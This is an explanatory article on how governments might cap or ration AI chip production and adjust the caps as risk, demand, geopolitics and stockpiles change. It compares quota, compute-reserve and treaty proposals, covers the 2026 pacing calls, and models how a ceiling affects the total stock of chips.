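# Adjusting limits on AI chip production as risk, demand, geopolitics and stockpiles change

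## What a limit on AI chip production would cover

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Training is the process by which a model learns from data, and running the finished model is called inference. Both take enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and an AI chip performs hundreds or thousands of trillions per second. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. Developers of the most capable models link tens of thousands of these chips in data centres.

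Because those developers need the chips, some researchers have proposed that governments limit how many the industry may make each year, and raise or lower the limit as circumstances change. No government appears to have done this as of early December 2026. Existing government restrictions on AI chips limit who may buy them.

### Why regulators look at hardware

The computation used to train notable AI models grew 350-million-fold over 13 years, doubling about every six months, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They give four reasons why computing capacity, or "compute", is easier to govern than the data and algorithms that AI also depends on.

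Compute is detectable because a large cluster of chips fills a building the size of several football fields and draws tens of megawatts of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms make the chips, so a regulator has few companies to oversee.

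Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably pick out a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, which needs about 10 megawatts and conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, chips are much easier to track before they leave the factory than after someone has hidden them, which is a large part of the appeal of regulating production.

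### Who makes AI chips, and where

A designer such as Nvidia designs the chip and sells it but owns no chip factory. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the circuit onto silicon wafers to make logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. The fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies quickly. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and HBM side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS.

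| Step | Main firms | Governments with authority over them |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of logic dies | TSMC; SMIC for Huawei | Taiwan; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; smaller volumes at ASE, Amkor and Intel | Taiwan; United States |

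The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Taiwan could therefore, in principle, cap production of most of the world's AI chips by itself, but it has shown little interest in doing so. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported in June that the government was considering limits on sales to China, but that unauthorised exports of AI chips there were not yet a crime in Taiwan. It also reported that leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable about restricting the industry behind the world's fifth-largest stock market.

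Taiwan's control over AI chip production will also weaken somewhat. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that advanced production in Japan was scheduled for 2028. A ceiling meant to last into the 2030s would therefore need the United States and Japan to agree, as well as Taiwan. South Korea could limit output by restricting the supply of memory. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, but this would work more slowly because it would hold back future fabs and leave existing ones running. China would have to agree separately, because a ceiling among the other five would leave Huawei's suppliers free to expand.

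The products a limit covers depend on which stage of this chain officials count. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Most of those dies went into phones, PCs and other products, so a cap on logic wafers would have also restricted those products. This overlap is shrinking. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) put AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output at just under 60% in 2026 and expect it to reach 86% in 2027.

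Counting only the scarcest component would not work for long either, because which component is scarcest keeps changing. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described logic as the main constraint and packaging as easing. Four months later, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. Finished chips are safer to count, and inspectors can recognise them. Unlike phone processors made on similar production lines, today's AI chips have a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It.

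### Four kinds of limit

A production ceiling, or quota, legally limits how many AI chips, or how much computing capacity, manufacturers may make in a given period. It applies regardless of who buys the chips or what they are for. The ceiling could be set at zero, which the draft treaty's notes describe as a fallback if monitoring fails.

An export ceiling limits how many chips a country or customer may receive, but not how many are made. A manufacturer that loses a sale in one country can make the same chip and sell it in another. All known chip restrictions now in force control sales rather than output. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the newest US rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. It does not limit how many chips American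 factories may produce.

Other proposals would regulate what people do with chips. A limit on training runs forbids training a model with more than a set number of operations. The strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from four proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A limit on data centres restricts how much computing capacity may work together in one place. Two of the same proposals would set maximum processing speeds of 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, on the order of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

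Limits on how chips are used target dangerous projects more precisely than a production ceiling, which reduces the supply for a hospital's diagnostic software as well as for the largest training run. But limits on use require someone to monitor every large installation for as long as it operates, and they fail wherever a site stays hidden. A production ceiling requires inspectors at only a few dozen plants, but it does not affect the installed stock of chips already in use. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include production caps, and both combine them with export controls and inspections.

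### Chips are a poor unit

A ceiling written as a fixed number of chips would allow more computing capacity with each new generation, because each generation is faster than the last. Counting chips is still the obvious approach, and officials already think in these terms. The draft American export rules described in The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* had tiers at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips.

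US export rules use a better unit, total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The B200, from the generation that makes up most of Nvidia's sales in 2026, performs about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. One B200 therefore counts as about 2.3 "H100-equivalents".

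Suppose a government had set a ceiling of one million chips a year when the H100 was the standard product. Once manufacturers switched to the B200, the same ceiling would allow the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s a year. If the government had instead set the ceiling at 15.8 billion TPP a year, manufacturers could make a million H100s or about 440,000 B200s, and the capacity added each year would stay the same.

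Counting chips would also distort design by giving every designer a reason to build fewer, bigger chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5% of the smartphone industry's 3-nanometre wafers to AI would yield either about 100,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips or about 300,000 of Google's TPU v7. Under a chip count, the Google batch would use three times as much quota, though both batches require the same amount of silicon.

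TPP ignores memory, so the H200 scores the same as the H100 despite having 141 gigabytes of HBM rather than 80. The extra memory matters a good deal when running large models. TPP also ignores algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI capability that a given amount of computation yields. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) warn in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. A TPP ceiling stops faster hardware from loosening the limit, but better software will still loosen it unless the ceiling is lowered.

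### How quickly output can change

An adjustable limit on AI chip production has to account for how long chips take to make. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If a regulator cut the number of wafers that fabs could start, shipments would continue at the old rate for at least four months. A cut at the packaging stage would reduce shipments in about two months, but unpackaged dies and memory would pile up in warehouses.

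Adding capacity takes far longer, though packaging is the quickest part to expand. Epoch AI's figures for CoWoS packaging are 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The market research firm TrendForce relayed industry estimates of as much as 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026. The pace of memory expansion is harder to estimate. Chiam and colleagues say that both TSMC and the memory makers have run out of clean-room space and must construct buildings before they can install more machines. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, even though customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

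Adding a new fab takes even longer. Wei's rule of thumb, quoted by the industry site SemiWiki, is two to three years to build one and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. It can sometimes move faster. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language account of the company's October 2026 earnings call, reports that TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. Developing a new generation of process technology and bringing it to volume production takes five to seven years, according to TSMC. TrendForce reported that Wei expected the company's record 2026 investment to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027.

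A ceiling is easier to lower than to raise. Officials can cut output within months, and they can restore it just as fast if the production lines are standing idle. But if TSMC has decided not to build a fab because of the ceiling, lifting it will produce no extra chips for three to five years. The industry is already making as many chips as it can, and Chiam and colleagues do not expect TSMC to catch up with demand before 2028. For now, a legal ceiling would change nothing unless it were set below what existing factories can make.

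### Four signals for moving a ceiling

Governments might have reason to revise a limit on AI chip production when the risks from AI, demand for chips, relations between chip-producing countries, or the size of stockpiles change. They could write a formula in advance that ties the limit to some measured quantity (an adjustment rule) or decide case by case (discretionary adjustment). A formula needs numbers, which are easier to get for some of these factors than for others.

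One usable measure of risk is the smallest amount of training computation that has produced a model able to pass a given test of dangerous capability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this amount to fall as algorithms improve, which would be a reason to tighten the ceiling over time. Measuring the amount is feasible, but agreeing on which test should count is harder, as the thousandfold spread in proposed training limits suggests.

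Orders are an unreliable measure of demand. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since every chief executive plans aggressively. TSMC's sales are firmer evidence. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* records that the company's forecast for 2026 growth rose from above 30% in April to 44% in October. In a shortage, though, sales reflect what TSMC could make rather than what customers wanted. The hourly price of renting an older chip is probably the better indicator. Chiam and colleagues found in March 2026 that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, which were by then almost two generations old. Rental prices would need careful handling as an indicator, because a ceiling on production raises them by creating scarcity, and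 a formula that raised the ceiling whenever prices rose would gradually undo the limit.

Geopolitics is harder to measure than risk, demand or stockpiles. A reasonable indicator is the share of world AI chip output that comes from countries that have accepted a common limit and let inspectors in. That share is zero because no such agreement is in force, and recent events give little reason to expect it to rise soon. In September, Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump had rejected a proposed slowdown in AI development on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. The executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. The proposal concerned the pace of model development, but a limit on chip production would face the same objection.

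Stockpiles are chips or key components that makers, buyers or governments hold unused. They matter because a company with a large stockpile can keep expanding for a while after a limit tightens. The most obvious indicator is the inventory that companies report in their annual accounts. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate how many chips and parts Nvidia and AMD hold, but it cannot do the same for Google and Amazon, whose accounts combine AI hardware with much larger businesses. Buyers' stocks are even harder to track. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide in the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Stocks can also grow quickly. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American controls blocked such sales. A regulator relying on annual accounts would have learned of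 these shipments months too late.

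## Proposals to cap or ration new AI chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes production quotas on AI chips that could be adjusted in response to risk, demand, geopolitics and stockpiles. The quotas are part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware controls intended to let governments stop anyone from training a dangerously powerful model. Other controls in the set include a world register of AI chips, identity checks on cloud providers' customers, and chips that stop working when their licence runs out.

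### Quotas for countries and manufacturers

Under the scheme, national and international authorities would first decide which chips count as "high-performance", using computing density, memory bandwidth or results on MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI hardware. The producing countries would then set quotas for their own manufacturers and coordinate them through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". The suggested members, which do not include China, are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

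Several countries help make each AI chip, so it is unclear whose quota a chip would count against. Taiwan would hold most of the world's allowance if quotas were assigned by where chips are manufactured, and the United States would if they were assigned by where the designer is based. Al Ramiah and colleagues refer to "domestic manufacturers" but do not settle the question, although the answer decides which government has the final say over most of the world's supply.

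Under the proposed enforcement rules, a manufacturer would need a licence to produce above a set amount. One that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines, design software and public contracts. Manufacturers would record every batch of wafers, with its own identifier, in a tamper-proof digital ledger. National regulators and international inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping records, much as drug regulators audit pharmaceutical plants. Governments could also pay manufacturers to comply. The precedent is the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which used subsidies as well as penalties to get farmers to grow less.

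In its one sentence on adjustment, the paper suggests that governments could change the quotas over time in response to the four signals, which would help stabilise supply and limit proliferation. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify who would decide, how often the quotas would be reviewed, or what formula would be used. They also don't say what should happen when the signals conflict, as they did in autumn 2026. TSMC's rising sales would have been a reason to raise a quota, and AI companies' warnings about their own models would have been a reason to cut it.

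The two precedents cited for the quotas don't settle this, because they work differently. A US agency sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs by estimating legitimate need, while the oil producers in OPEC negotiate their quotas with each other.

Stockpiles are the only signal the proposal would make much easier to measure. The world register would record how many chips each plant makes and sells. A separate chain-of-custody record would track each chip from owner to owner, so regulators could see who was hoarding them.

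### Training thresholds as a model for quotas

Al Ramiah and colleagues say much more about revising a different limit, the one on training runs. A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise the threshold as algorithms improve. The panel would follow a broad set of capability tests and would have grounds to lower the threshold whenever a new model matched the previous best results with less computation.

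They would not let test results trigger a pause directly, because a test cannot reveal a danger nobody has thought of. They also want a substantial safety margin, since the tests are imprecise. On the legal side, they cite the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without Parliament's full approval.

A chip quota could borrow some of this. A standing panel with fixed meeting dates and published tests would at least establish who gives advice and how often. The formula is harder to borrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If the training threshold were 10^25 operations, the panel would have to lower it to about 3.3 × 10^24 after a year to keep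 the largest legal model roughly as capable as before.

If the panel instead divided the annual chip quota by three, developers would still own all the chips from earlier years. Better algorithms would let each of those chips do three times as much work, and even a quota of zero would not cancel that gain.

Timing is also a problem, because chip production takes months to cut and years to expand, whereas a regulator can change a training threshold overnight at little cost. The panel would have to announce chip quotas well in advance, using evidence that would be old by the time the quotas took effect. Capability tests also measure only risk, not demand, geopolitics or stockpiles, any of which might be a reason to raise the quota again.

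### Objections to a crude quota

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues had already considered an annual limit on the production of AI computing capacity, which they called a "compute quota" and described as crude. They acknowledged that a government might want to slow AI down because developers may be unable to protect their models from theft, safety measures may lag behind capabilities, or society may need time to prepare. But they had several objections to a quota.

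A quota would raise the price of computing, and the people who already struggle to afford it would suffer most. It would limit the number of chips without giving the government any new power to choose who gets them, so the market would still determine where they go. The companies training the most powerful models are among the buyers best able to pay, so a quota intended as a safety measure could easily leave them well supplied while universities and small firms went without.

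It is less clear that chipmakers would lose money under a quota. In a competitive industry, a quota can raise profits as a cartel does, by cutting output and pushing up prices, and producers sometimes lobby for quotas. Sastry and colleagues concede this but expect the opposite for AI chips. A few firms dominate the market and can already set high prices, so a further restriction would probably reduce their sales without earning them much more per chip. Those firms would then oppose the quota for as long as it lasted. The quota's design could change this. If governments divided it according to past output, for example, some established firms might come to like it because it would keep new rivals small.

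The most damaging objection to an adjustable ceiling is that it discourages investment. Manufacturers that expect a quota will build fewer fabs, so each year of tight limits reduces how far output can rise afterwards.

How much a quota would slow AI is also uncertain. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations in AI methods and calculates how many would have fit under various caps on operations or hardware. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though future innovations may need larger experiments than past ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists as an open question whether blocking access to computing would instead speed up algorithmic progress.

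### Buying the chips instead

Sastry and colleagues describe an alternative that would control the release of chips rather than their production. One or more governments would set up a compute reserve, a public body that would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips at market price, then resell them or rent out time on them at a pace it chose. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already lets the government have its own orders filled first. Manufacturers could still sell everything they made, so they would still have a reason to build fabs. The reserve could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted.

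In the proposal's example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. At its first review, it decides that AI is advancing somewhat too quickly for society to adapt. It fills half of each order from the previous six months, buys the other half itself and keeps those chips for at least another six months.

Suppose customers order a million chips every six months and manufacturers make them all. The reserve makes the same decision at its first two reviews, then reverses it at the third and releases all the chips it holds.

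| Six-month period | Chips made | Chips released to customers | Chips in reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |

Customers end up with three million chips, the same number as they would without a reserve. Some of the chips arrive a year late, and in the third period customers receive twice the normal supply. So the reserve slows growth for a year and then makes it unusually fast. Releasing the backlog at 250,000 chips per period would avoid the surge, but it would take two years, and the chips would age in the meantime.

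The reserve's one large advantage over a quota is speed. The chips already exist by the time of each review, so a decision to release or withhold them changes supply almost at once. Raising a production ceiling adds supply slowly if nobody has built the fabs, but a reserve with a million chips in storage can release them at any time.

Customers would probably learn to exploit the 50% rule, though. A company that wants 100,000 chips and expects to get half its order will ask for 200,000. Because the reserve buys whatever the customer doesn't get, the customer risks nothing by padding the order unless the reserve unexpectedly fills it in full. TSMC's chief executive already has trouble working out real demand from customers' forecasts, and a reserve would make those forecasts less reliable. Basing each customer's share on past purchases would reduce the padding, but it would also favour the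 companies that are already largest.

### What a reserve would cost

The first cost is buying the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the million chips in the example would cost $31 billion. The real figure would be higher, because AI chips typically last only a few years, so the world stock of about 20 million implies that manufacturers make several million a year. Holding back half of them would cost tens of billions of dollars every six months, even if many were cheaper than an H100.

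The reserve's purchases might also push up prices for everyone else. Sastry and colleagues add that the reserve could become a big enough customer to bargain prices down. That would save public money but make new fabs less profitable, which would weaken the incentive to build them. Preserving that incentive was a main reason for preferring a reserve to a quota. It is also unclear what "fair market value" would mean once a single buyer took nearly the whole supply.

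Stored chips also lose value. A reserve that kept H100s until the much faster B200 appeared would own hardware that customers wanted much less. This loss might be small during a shortage, when rents can rise even for old chips, as they did in early 2026. But the reserve would cause part of the shortage by holding chips back and would ease it by releasing them, so it would tend to sell just as prices were falling.

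Sastry and colleagues suggest that the reserve could recover some of its costs by letting people use the stored chips for graphics rendering, less risky AI projects or an international research programme. The reserve would then be running data centres and checking what users did there, rather than keeping the chips in a warehouse.

Even then, companies could undermine the slowdown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to pace AI, points out that serving customers, doing safety work and advancing the frontier all compete for the same chips inside an AI company. If a company could rent the reserve's chips to serve its customers, it could move its own chips from that work to training. To prevent this, the reserve would have to monitor its tenants' other hardware too.

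### The comparison with central banks

If a reserve were the only source of advanced chips, its officials could decide which companies, and perhaps which countries, are able to develop advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this could give too much power to member states or individual policymakers. They observe that societies rarely let officials set the pace of a whole technical field, and they leave open whether doing so would ever be wise.

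Proponents of a compute reserve point to central banks as evidence that such an institution is feasible. A central bank influences the amount of money in an economy, and governments design modern ones to be as free as possible from party politics and private commercial interests. A compute reserve would similarly influence the supply of chips, meeting on a schedule to review the evidence and decide how many to release. It could also publish the measures of safety and social resilience that AI companies and governments would have to meet before the next release, so that they would know what to work on.

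The comparison with central banks is helpful on procedure but weaker on independence. Many central banks have a numerical target, such as 2% inflation, which lets the public judge whether they are doing their job. A compute reserve would have to balance innovation and growth against safety and security, and there is no agreed number for that balance, so outsiders would struggle to tell a cautious decision from a favour to a well-connected company.

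Unlike a central bank, which can create money, a compute reserve would need tens of billions of dollars from governments, and the politicians who approved its budget would have influence over it. A central bank can also take money out of circulation, whereas the reserve could slow the arrival of new chips but could not recall those it had already sold.

As Sastry and colleagues note, central banks also serve a single country or region. A reserve shared by several countries would have to divide chips among them, even though some are rivals. Such a reserve looks more like OPEC, which they also mention as a precedent. A reserve belonging to one country would avoid the bargaining, but a country that slows down may achieve little if its competitors don't follow.

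### A treaty that relies on monitoring

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. They believe that AI far more capable than humans, if built with anything like current methods, would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors could visit.

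The draft is surprisingly permissive about chip production, given how strict the rest of it is. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one from the fabrication of its memory and logic dies to its installation in a declared data centre. If inspectors couldn't monitor a plant properly, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

One reason for this is that people could keep using the chips to run existing AI models, and Scher and colleagues want to preserve those benefits. Another is that it would give countries an incentive to join. Members could make and buy AI chips, while sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial.

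The drawback of keeping existing AI chips and the factories that make them is a shorter "breakout time", the time a country would need to build a superintelligent AI after abandoning the agreement. A country could move much faster with these in place than if the world had dismantled them, when rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for a more politically realistic agreement.

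A complete ban on new AI chips is a proposed fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would reduce the risk of diversion, the movement of chips from approved to unapproved buyers. But as the notes on *If Anyone Builds It* point out, the world would lose the benefits of using those chips in harmless applications. Inspectors would still have to visit chip factories to make sure they weren't making AI chips.

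The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because the equipment can add to a country's supply for many years, while AI chips have a working life of a few years. Members could normally sell chips to one another, and the sales would be recorded. To sell chipmaking equipment, they would need the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues particularly worry about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

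This worry applies to production ceilings in general. The idle factories that make a ceiling easy to raise also make it easy to break.

### The production ceiling inside the treaty

Article VI of the draft also lets the Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing countries from building up stocks that would shorten their breakout time.

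This proposal comes closest of the three to an adjustment rule, because it sets next year's limit at the number of chips that went out of use plus a small allowance for growth. If owners retired the equivalent of two million H100s in a year and the council allowed another half a million for growth, the limit would be 2.5 million. Inspectors would have most of the numbers they needed, because each country would have to update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days, and a broken chip would count as working until the agreement's technical body certified its destruction. The draft doesn't specify how much growth counts as "modest" or how often the council should reconsider.

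The council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new limit. If they couldn't agree, nothing would change, which would favour whichever government preferred the current limit or no limit. It would be hard to tighten the limit quickly in response to a new danger or to loosen it when the danger passed.

Other parts of the draft allow faster action. A Director-General could change the training thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council appoints the Director-General for four years and can dismiss them. This emergency power also covers the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research, but the draft does not mention production limits as part of it. That omission may make sense, because a 30-day change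 in production would have little effect on the number of chips in use.

Taiwan would not have a seat on the initial council. Scher and colleagues hope it would accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. It is less clear whether Taiwan would let the United States and China set the output of its most important industry.

They also don't expect limits on hardware to be enough, because better algorithms would keep making existing chips more useful. Their agreement would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that they include the ban only because they see no other way to make the agreement work.

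### What the 2026 calls for pacing ask for

Calls to slow down AI became much more prominent in 2026, including from the companies that build it. The best-known ones would slow the development of AI models but not limit chip production.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the letter asks for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". That wording is broad enough to include a chip quota but doesn't call for one. AI Futures Project takes "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a certain level of capability arrive, which a chip quota might do indirectly.

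Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Pacing in this plan means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to check, without halting the training of models.

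The follow-up at the end of November went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises. None of them limits the production of chips. In brief, they are:

- companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before its general release;
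- a government agency or an approved third party must test and audit the models;
- independent evaluators must have nearly the same access as employees;
- companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait;
- authorities can block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security fall short of what its capabilities require.

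The last two would be a kind of adjustable limit. The regulator could lengthen a delay or stop a project when safety fell behind, and a compute reserve would apply much the same test before releasing more chips. Unlike a reserve, the regulator could act on one dangerous model within days, without reducing everyone's supply of hardware or spending billions of dollars on chips. But it would need good information from inside every frontier company, and it could only restrain companies within its jurisdiction.

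UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to the November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

Amodei does ask for controls on hardware, but only on who gets it. In his November essay, he supports keeping US export controls. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also backs three bills on chip exports and security (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). This fits with his view that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Export controls reduce China's chip supply without reducing America's, whereas a production ceiling would probably reduce both.

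Anthropic's own slowdown doesn't involve giving up chips either. Mynavi News reports that the company has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while smaller research projects continue. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research into making the next one more capable.

A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would need both the United States and China to agree, and neither government welcomed even the milder September plan. President Trump rejected it. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and China's Global Times newspaper described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have cooperated a little since then. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline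 with China for reporting AI incidents.

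## How a production ceiling changes the total stock of chips

A production ceiling controls only the new chips added each year, but how much AI the world can train and run depends on the whole installed stock. A simple equation connects the two:

next year's stock = (1 − d) × this year's stock + new chips

Here d is the share of the stock that owners retire each year because the chips have failed or are no longer worth running.

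### A worked illustration

Suppose the stock is 100 units of computing capacity, owners retire 15% of it a year, and a fixed ceiling lets manufacturers add 50 units a year. After one year the stock is 85 + 50 = 135. After two years it is about 165, and after three it is about 190, nearly double the original stock.

Growth slows because retirements increase with the stock while production stays the same. It stops at a stock of about 333 units, where the 15% retired each year equals the 50 units produced. In general, under a fixed ceiling the stock moves towards the ceiling divided by the annual retirement rate, d. When d is 15%, the remaining gap halves about every four years.

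A ceiling of 15 units replaces the retired chips and holds the stock at 100. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty works this way, apart from its small allowance for growth. A ceiling of zero shrinks the stock by 15% a year.

The effect of a ceiling also depends on whether it limits the number of chips or their total capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, expects the stock to grow 1.35-fold a year from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them. If a ceiling fixed the number of chips made each year and each year's chips were 35% better than the last, the capacity added would rise from 50 units in the first year to 91 in the third.

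| Years after the ceiling starts | 50 units of capacity a year | Fixed number of chips, improving 35% a year | 15 units a year | No production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 135 | 135 | 100 | 85 |
| 2 | 165 | 182 | 100 | 72 |
| 3 | 190 | 246 | 100 | 61 |
| 5 | 230 | 448 | 100 | 44 |

### The real stock

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were less than a year old. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

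No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates these figures from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. Epoch AI then converts each chip model into H100-equivalents using the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

If governments had frozen production at the 2025 level, and owners retired 15% of their chips a year, the stock would have grown from 20 million to about 30 million in 2026, 39 million in 2027 and 47 million in 2028. Without a ceiling, Epoch AI expects two- to threefold growth, which would bring the stock to 40 to 60 million by the end of 2026. So freezing production would slow growth a lot, but the stock would still more than double in three years.

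Holding the stock at 20 million H100-equivalents would take a much lower ceiling of about 3 million a year, less than a quarter of what the industry sold in 2025. In a mature industry, most production replaces old equipment, so a ceiling that allowed only replacement would be a modest cut. AI chip production is growing so fast that the same rule would stop most of it.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. If production had stopped that day, the working stock would still have grown by 25% to 67% as data centres installed the chips they had already bought.

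### Room for the largest developers to grow

Even if the total stock of chips stopped growing, this would not immediately restrain the companies that train the most capable models, because they could take over capacity that others use. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing capacity had less than half of the world's working total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% between them. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds were using much of the rest.

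OpenAI had been roughly quadrupling its computing capacity each year. If the world's stock of chips had stopped growing when OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of it, the two could have quadrupled their capacity once more, to 80% of the stock, by outbidding other users. Such transfers already happen. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

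The largest developers might therefore keep growing for a year or more under a production ceiling, but the ceiling would eventually restrain them. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on total chip production once they have absorbed most of the existing supply.

### How quickly owners retire chips

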